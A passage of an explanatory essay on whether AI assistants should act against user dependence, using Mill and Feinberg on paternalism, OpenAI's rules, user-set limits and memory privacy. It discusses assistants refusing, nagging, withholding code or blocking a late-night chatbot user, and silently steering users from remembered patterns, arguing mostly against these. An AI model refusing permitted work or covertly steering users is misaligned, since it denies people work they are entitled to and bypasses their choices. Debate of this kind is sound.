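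Users can also switch much of this off. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. A programmer could say "just give me the code", and the maker of a coding tool could presumably choose the same setting for all its users.

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, but they have tested some of the behaviour. After updating ChatGPT with help from more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company said the update had cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about mental and emotional distress by 65–80%. These figures measure ChatGPT's replies, so they can't show whether anyone came to depend on it less.

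### Is it any of the assistant's business?

Some people would find even the question in January presumptuous, because they asked for code and are entitled to become dependent on an assistant if they want to. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for leaving them alone in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use its power over competent adults against their will only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good is a reason to argue or plead with them, but never to compel them. One of Mill's grounds was that people know their own circumstances far better than outsiders do, so outsiders who interfere rely on general presumptions that may be wrong for that person.

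The model shows how this could happen. Suppose an assistant made everyone write every fourth function by hand. Over 500 tasks, a programmer whose k is 3 would gain 250 hours. But for someone whose k is 0.5, the average time per task is 4 − 0.5p, so they would lose about 62 hours. If a quarter of users were like the first programmer and the rest like the second, the rule would still save time overall, because for every four users, one would gain 250 hours and the other three would lose about 187 between them. An assistant designed only to minimize total hours would impose the rule, even though it made three in four users worse off. If the assistant offered the rule instead, people could also consider things it had no information about, such as having to collect a child at five.

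An assistant that doubts its user's requests is also worse at its job. A programmer repairing a payment system late at night needs a function, and a conversation about practice would delay the repair. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that heavy-handed guidance can provoke "reactance", the urge to resist pressure, and make people use the assistant less. If they switch to one that never comments, they lose any protection the more careful assistant offered.

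These arguments are strong against refusing or nagging, but much weaker against asking a single question. Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is time, and the danger isn't certain, the passer-by should warn him and let him choose. The programmer's year left plenty of time for a warning. Mill also thought that our mental and moral powers, like our muscles, improve only with use, so he would surely have cared about the programmer's decline, though he didn't think it gave anyone the right to force them to practise.

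Feinberg's *Harm to Self* distinguishes hard from soft paternalism. Hard paternalists would protect competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices. Soft paternalists would interfere only when a choice isn't voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. The passer-by who grabs the man on the bridge could be a soft paternalist, since the man may not know the bridge is unsafe.

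The programmer asked for each function voluntarily, but it is doubtful whether they agreed to the total. Soft paternalism therefore supports asking them about the year as a whole, but gives no reason to interfere once they have understood and answered. It also supports a short pause for the person who is talking to a chatbot at two in the morning against their own resolution. If they thought about it calmly and still wanted to talk, blocking the chatbot would be hard paternalism.

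Mill and Feinberg were mostly concerned with laws and social pressure, and a company that declines to write a function isn't coercing anyone. The programmer can write it by hand or go elsewhere. But someone whose employer allows only one assistant, or who can no longer write the function, is much less free to ignore what the assistant does.

### When people cancel their own limits

An assistant can enforce a limit that someone requested without being paternalistic. A hotel that rings a guest at six because they asked for a wake-up call is providing a service, even if the guest would rather sleep. An assistant that holds back every fourth function at the programmer's request is also providing a service.

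The difficulty comes on a busy Thursday, when the programmer who set the rule says, "Forget the rule and write it." Under earlier versions of OpenAI's Spec, a user's later instruction replaced an earlier one that it contradicted. That is sensible for most work, since people often correct themselves. But if the assistant treats a limit this way, the limit stops applying in the situation the programmer set it for.

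Always favoring what the programmer wanted in January would be a mistake too. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill generally trusted people to judge their own interests, but he made an exception for irrevocable decisions about what will be best for them in the distant future, because they have no experience of it yet. In January the programmer knew nothing about the job they might have by autumn. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, might have learned something about her health since then.

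Delaying changes to a limit is a reasonable compromise. In the 2020 social media experiment, changes took effect only the next day. A delay like that should work well for the person at two in the morning, who may be glad by breakfast that they couldn't change the limit. It is less suitable for the programmer, who could lose a customer by waiting a day.

The programmer could agree on exceptions in January instead. There is a deadline most weeks, so an exception for deadlines would soon undo the rule, but a fixed number of skips wouldn't. Suppose they have forty tasks a month, are meant to do ten by hand, and may skip three of those ten. In the model, the time saved depends only on the share of tasks they do by hand, so using all three skips would lose three-tenths of the benefit.

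When a person cancels a limit once, an assistant usually can't tell whether they have changed their mind or given in to pressure. If the programmer cancels it thirty times in a row, they either no longer want the limit or want one that is harder to escape, and the assistant can ask which.

### What the assistant has to remember

An assistant must keep some record of the functions it writes to notice that it has written four hundred, but the record can be very small. To leave every fourth function to the programmer, it needs only a running count from one to four, and it can store the programmer's answer from January in a sentence. Isolation is much harder to notice without prying. An assistant might need a record of months of conversations about someone's sister to see that they have stopped talking to her about their worries, and the sister never agreed to be in that record.

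OpenAI's new rules address part of this problem. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a user who asks ChatGPT to write to their colleagues about changing restaurants. If the user has told ChatGPT in another conversation that they are pregnant, ChatGPT should leave that out of the message. This avoids revealing the pregnancy to the colleagues, but OpenAI still holds the information.

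As Mowshowitz summarises the guidance, GPT should also use what it remembers silently or naturally where possible. That is fine when it remembers that someone is vegetarian. But if an assistant remembered a pattern and silently began giving hints, it would be steering the programmer without their knowledge. It should tell them what it has noticed and let them decide.

It also matters who can see the record. If the programmer's employer pays for the assistant, a manager might take "38 functions out of 40" as a reason to replace the programmer. Keeping the count on the programmer's own computer would reduce that risk. The programmer should also be able to delete it, although that removes the evidence of the pattern. If they use three assistants, each one's record will be incomplete. Timing the function they write alone each month would reveal a decline whichever assistants they used, without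 any company having to keep a record.
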